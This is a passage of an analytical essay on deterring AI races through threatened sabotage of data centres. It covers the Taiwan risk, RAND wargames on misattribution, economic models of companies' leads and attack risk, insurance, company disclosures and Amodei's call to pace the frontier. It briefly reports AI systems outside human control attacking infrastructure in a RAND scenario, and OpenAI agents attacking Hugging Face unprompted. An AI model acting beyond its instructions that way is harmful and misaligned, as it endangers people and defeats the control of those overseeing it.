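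Nuclear powers have occasionally fought each other without using nuclear weapons. In May 2025, India and Pakistan attacked each other's military bases during four days of fighting, then agreed to stop. An attack on a data centre need not lead to nuclear war either. But neither India nor Pakistan was trying to prevent the other from becoming permanently dominant. A state that attacked for that reason would find it harder to stop while its rival's project was still running.

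The victim's response would also depend on whether it thought the attack was justified. Rehman and colleagues call MAIM's threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage in response is self-defence. But Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments currently regard training AI as normal business and firing missiles at data centres as an outrage. An American president would be under heavy pressure to hit back if the public saw an unprovoked attack on a private company.

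### Taiwan

China could do the most lasting damage to American AI without attacking the United States, by blockading or invading Taiwan, which it claims as its territory. Either move could cut off supply from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. This would resemble the last column of the chip table, where halting production caused a longer delay than losing existing chips.

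However, a blockade would not delay American developers if they already had all the chips they needed. An earlier blockade would do more damage, but China would have less evidence at that point that superintelligence was coming. A blockade would also hurt Chinese developers, who use Nvidia chips that TSMC makes. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, which will weaken China's ability to cut off the supply if production there keeps growing.

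War over Taiwan would also make other attacks more likely. Delaney thinks strikes on American data centres would seem less outlandish to Chinese leaders if the two countries were already fighting over the island. A conflict that began for reasons unrelated to AI could therefore lead to a preventive attack that neither government would have launched in peacetime. An attack on AI could also lead to war over Taiwan, if American leaders took it as a sign that China was about to move against the island.

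### Blaming the wrong attacker

Officials made that connection in exercises that RAND ran in 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour scenario with 50 participants in total. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were mostly analysts. Participants played the president's senior security advisers after a huge cyberattack on American vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who was responsible, but a week later in the scenario they learned that AI systems outside anyone's control had carried out the attack.

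The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| An AI system outside human control | Work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop it from spreading |

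Participants thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Those who blamed China would have prepared to confront it when they turned out to need its help. Participants also identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have broken into.

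The scenario was about an attack on public infrastructure. An attack that only ruined a training run would create less pressure to act, but it might be even harder to trace, because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons. While training Llama 3, for example, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most from faulty hardware. Sabotage could go unnoticed among such faults, and a nervous government could also mistake a series of ordinary failures for sabotage.

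Hendrycks and Khoja argue that anonymous sabotage can deter, but a victim that wants to retaliate will still look for someone to blame. If Russia secretly sabotaged an American project, the United States might blame China.

Participants in the RAND exercises also became more aggressive when they were unsure whether more attacks would follow. This suggests that the limited sabotage used as a warning under MAIM could make a rival more aggressive, rather than more cautious as intended.

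## What the threat of attack does to AI companies' incentives

Private companies own most of the AI models and data centres that a foreign state might attack. A rival's reasons to strike depend partly on how fast these companies work, how much they reveal and how well they protect their sites. In the 2013 race model, a longer lead can only help the team that has it. If a longer lead also makes sabotage more likely, a company might prefer a shorter one.

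### The most profitable lead

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an American company is L months ahead of its Chinese rivals. Each month of lead earns it $10 billion a year, because customers pay more for the best model. Each further month is harder to gain, so keeping a lead of L months costs L²/2 billion dollars a year. Yearly profit is then 10L − L²/2 billion dollars, which peaks at $50 billion with a lead of ten months.

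Now suppose that each month of lead adds one percentage point to the yearly chance that China disables the company's project. An attack would cost $400 billion in wrecked equipment and lost sales. If the company bears S billion dollars of that loss, its expected yearly profit is

10L − L²/2 − SL/100

and its most profitable lead is 10 − S/100 months.

| Case | Loss the company bears | Most profitable lead | Yearly chance of attack | Expected yearly profit |
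|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | None | 10 months | 0% | $50 billion |
| Company bears the whole loss | $400 billion | 6 months | 6% | $18 billion |
| State or insurers bear half | $200 billion | 8 months | 8% | $32 billion |
| State or insurers bear three-quarters | $100 billion | 9 months | 9% | $40.5 billion |
| State or insurers bear it all | None | 10 months | 10% | $50 billion |

The last three rows assume that the company pays nothing for its cover. A fully compensated company behaves as if there were no threat, even though it now has a 10% chance of being attacked each year.

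An insurer could avoid encouraging this risk by charging more for a longer lead. In the example, a fair premium for covering half the loss would be $2 billion a year for each month of lead. That equals what the cover would save the company on average, so the company would again choose a six-month lead. But an insurer would find it hard to measure the lead, and even harder to judge how a foreign government would react to it.

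The threat of attack gives a company reason to shorten its lead only because a longer lead makes an attack more likely. If the chance of attack were 6 percent a year whatever the company did, the threat would cost it an average of $24 billion a year, but its best lead would still be ten months. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in 2026 were closer to this fixed risk, because they were part of a war that was not about AI and Amazon could hardly have avoided them by slowing its research.

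Competition at home also weakens the reason for restraint. Suppose four American companies are in the same position, the chance of attack depends on their average lead, and an attack would cost each of them $400 billion. Each extra month of one company's lead then adds only a quarter as much risk as it would if that company were alone, so each chooses a lead of nine months. The yearly chance of attack is 9 percent, and each company expects to earn $13.5 billion. Each would expect to earn $18 billion if all four stopped at six months, but any one of them could earn more by pulling ahead of the others.

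### Reasons to hurry, hide and fortify

The threat of attack might lead a company close to finishing a decisive project to hurry, because each extra year gives a rival another chance to strike. Suppose success is worth 100 and an attack would end the project for good. A careful plan takes three years and has a 5 percent chance of ending in a ruinous accident, while a hurried plan takes two years and has a 20 percent chance.

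| Yearly chance of attack | Expected value of the careful plan | Expected value of the hurried plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 80 |
| 10% | 69 | 65 |
| 20% | 49 | 51 |

The company is better off hurrying once the yearly chance of attack exceeds about 16 percent. That is high, given that RAND's researchers consider preventive war unlikely. But if hurrying raised the chance of an accident only to 10 percent, a 5 percent yearly chance of attack would be almost enough to make the company hurry.

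The result is very different if rivals attack only hurried projects. At a 20 percent yearly chance of attack, the hurried plan is still worth 51, but the careful plan is worth 95. MAIM can therefore make a company more careful only if the company believes being careful will protect it from sabotage. If it expects sabotage either way, the threat gives it a reason to hurry.

Secrecy might lower the risk of attack without slowing the company down. If the company in the first example hid enough to halve the risk that each month of lead creates, its best lead would rise from six months to eight, and its expected profit from $18 billion to $32 billion. Complete secrecy would be bad for business, since companies have to impress investors, customers and potential employees. They can more easily hide their research methods and unreleased models while advertising the products they sell. But those methods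 and models are what a foreign government would most need to see to judge whether an intelligence recursion had begun.

Companies can also make an attack less damaging. RAND's study of preventive attack, which Clark quotes, suggests "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" if the path to AGI depends on enormous computing power. Suppose spare sites cost the company in the first example $10 billion a year and halve its loss from an attack. It would then keep an eight-month lead and expect to earn $22 billion after paying for the sites, $4 billion more than without them.

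If China decided whether to attack based only on the length of the lead, the spare sites would raise the yearly chance of attack from 6 to 8 percent. They would then add $14 billion a year to the company's profit, so the company would pay at most that much for them. They would be worth more to the company if they also made China less inclined to attack, since an attack would achieve less. They might be worth even more to the country, but the company would have no commercial reason to pay for benefits that go to others.

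The government can also provide protection that a company cannot buy, such as air defences, secret intelligence about foreign hackers and a threat of military retaliation. A company that feared attack would have more reason to ask for this help and to accept closer government supervision in return.

### Losses that fall on other people

A war over AI would mostly harm people who own no part of an AI company. If an attack in the first example also did $600 billion of harm to everyone else, the company would still choose a six-month lead and expect to earn $18 billion a year. Other people would face a 6 percent chance each year of losing $600 billion, an average loss of $36 billion a year. Counting only these gains and losses, the country would be better off if the company had no lead.

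A lead can also help the rest of the country, for example through better products or stronger defences. If each month of lead were worth another $6 billion a year to everyone else, six months would be the best lead for the country too. A government that valued military superiority even more highly might want the company to go faster. But the company would choose the best lead for its country only by coincidence.

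Limited liability widens the gap between private and public losses, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. If the company in the example were worth only $100 billion, its owners could lose at most $100 billion and would prefer a nine-month lead. A developer that rents computing power from a cloud company does not own the chips that a missile would destroy, though it would lose the use of them.

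Insurance would probably cover little of the loss from an open war, because insurers usually exclude war from commercial property policies. It is less clear how they would treat covert sabotage. In 2017, a destructive computer program called NotPetya, which the United States blamed on the Russian military, damaged thousands of computers at the drug company Merck. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, some of which refused to pay because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action". A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the company settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024.

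Insurers have since narrowed their cover. In 2022 Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, told its members to exclude from stand-alone cyber policies any losses from war and from state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function or defend itself. The second exclusion might apply to an attack that shut down a large part of a country's cloud services, but not to the sabotage of a single training run. An AI company may therefore be able to insure against the small attacks near the bottom of the escalation ladder but not against the worst ones.

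The state might help cover the losses from a larger attack. In 1942, for example, the United States set up the War Damage Corporation to insure private property against enemy attack. If AI companies expected similar help after an attack on their data centres, they would have less reason to avoid provoking one. A government could offset this by helping only companies that met conditions on security or the pace of research.

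### Why a rival may treat a company as part of its state

Before attacking a company's project, a foreign government would have to judge whether the company's abilities effectively belonged to its home state. According to a 2025 study by Xiao, quoted by Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers made that connection with AlphaGo. However, AlphaGo's developer, DeepMind, was based in London and linked to the United States through its owner, Google's parent company Alphabet.

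The example shows that Chinese researchers could draw this connection even when the product was a board-game program made in another country. But military researchers may discuss a danger that their government does not take seriously enough to act on, so the example does not show that Chinese leaders would attack a company for this reason.

American companies have since given rivals stronger grounds for suspicion. Patell and Guest note that in 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A Chinese official could easily conclude from such statements that the company and the American government were working towards the same goal.

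The relationship between Anthropic and the American government has also been hostile at times. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's Claude models after a dispute with the company over their military use. Anthropic was also sending senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control. The dispute with the department shows that Anthropic does not simply follow the military's wishes. But the government can restrict a company's technology through export controls, and a rival might fear that the government could take over the technology in an emergency.

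A company's incentive to keep its distance from the state depends partly on how rival countries see the relationship between the two. If China would treat every leading American laboratory as a military asset anyway, refusing military contracts would not make a company much safer, so it would have less reason to turn down the money and protection. If China did distinguish between companies, accepting those contracts could make a company a more likely target.

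### What companies have disclosed and done

Anthropic published a long list of risks when it filed to go public in October 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called them some of the most extreme risk factors in IPO history. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. The company also said its models might develop too quickly for it to adopt adequate safety measures, according to SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

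Several of the risks concern China. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warned that tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors elsewhere develop faster. It also warned that the United States might restrict its dealings with customers linked to China, and that China might limit access to American models in return. The China-related risks also include cyber threats.

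The warning about regulation reflects a fear of falling behind, whereas the threat of preventive attack matters most to a company that is far ahead, so the two fears would push a company in opposite directions. But American law requires companies to tell investors about important risks, so a warning in a filing does not show how likely managers think the danger is or whether it has changed their plans.

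The large cloud companies have issued more general warnings for years. In their annual reports, Alphabet has listed sabotage and terrorist attacks among the dangers to its systems, Amazon has listed armed hostilities, and Microsoft has warned of armed conflict and hackers who work for governments. These warnings cover services as varied as email and online shopping and do not single out attacks meant to stop advanced AI.

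It is also hard to tell from the location of data centres whether companies are responding to the threat of attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* suggests that data centres may attract more attention from adversaries who want to harm their rivals. But companies choose sites mainly for electricity, land, network connections and closeness to customers. One of the world's largest clusters of data centres is in northern Virginia, near Washington, a poor location for a company worried about war. OpenAI's first large Stargate site is in Abilene, Texas, a much more isolated city that is more like the remote sites supporters of MAIM recommend, but cheap land and available power are enough to explain the choice.

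When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukrainian ministries and the country's largest bank moved data to data centres abroad so they could keep operating. This suggests that an AI company threatened with attack might also move its work before it considered slowing down. However, moving a large training run would be much harder than moving a bank's records, because few sites have enough chips.

AI companies have made firmer commitments on computer security, but mostly to prevent theft. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to invest in protecting the weights of their unreleased models. Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard in May 2025 to defend its model weights against criminals and corporate spies, among others. The standard was not meant to stop state hacking programmes that specifically targeted the company, the attackers most likely to attempt the sabotage described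 in MAIM.

Theft gives companies a good reason to spend more on security even if they don't expect sabotage. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* describes a wave of cyberattacks on the AI industry's software suppliers, in which hackers stole valuable data and planted backdoors (hidden means of access) on developers' computers. Google's security researchers linked one of the largest attacks to North Korea. Hackers also stole and auctioned data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. A backdoor could later help someone disrupt a project, but the harm in these cases was mainly stolen information.

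There is no clear public evidence that fear of a foreign attack has made any AI company slow down or speed up. Better security, more data centres and warnings to investors all have ordinary commercial explanations. The lack of evidence could mean that companies consider an attack unlikely, that they expect others to bear most of the loss, or that they discuss the danger only in private.

### Dario Amodei's case for a slower pace

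The head of Anthropic has called for slower AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) names two developments that changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the creation of better AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face without being told to. Neither reason is the danger that a foreign state might attack Anthropic.

Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to make their systems safer.

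The second step addresses the problem in the earlier example, where each of the four companies would prefer joint restraint but gains by pulling ahead. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination raise legal difficulties and would need government support. Joint limits could lower the risk of a preventive attack as well as an accident, provided they shortened the American lead or made it less alarming.

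But Amodei wants a slower pace without giving up the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he supports cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which limit China's access to advanced chips. If both countries slowed down equally, the American lead, measured in months, would remain, and so would part of China's motive to attack. China would still have more time to catch up, develop countermeasures or negotiate, making a sudden and irreversible shift in power less likely.

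Amodei's November essay also calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which is close to the intelligence recursion that supporters of MAIM want to deter. If American companies held back because of such a law, their restraint would not be evidence that deterrence had worked. It might still reassure China if Chinese officials could verify that the companies were obeying the law and believed that secret government projects were too.

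Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Amodei relies too little on international cooperation. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. China could see efforts to slow it down as hostile, so even a plan to gain time for safety might give it a reason to retaliate against American companies.
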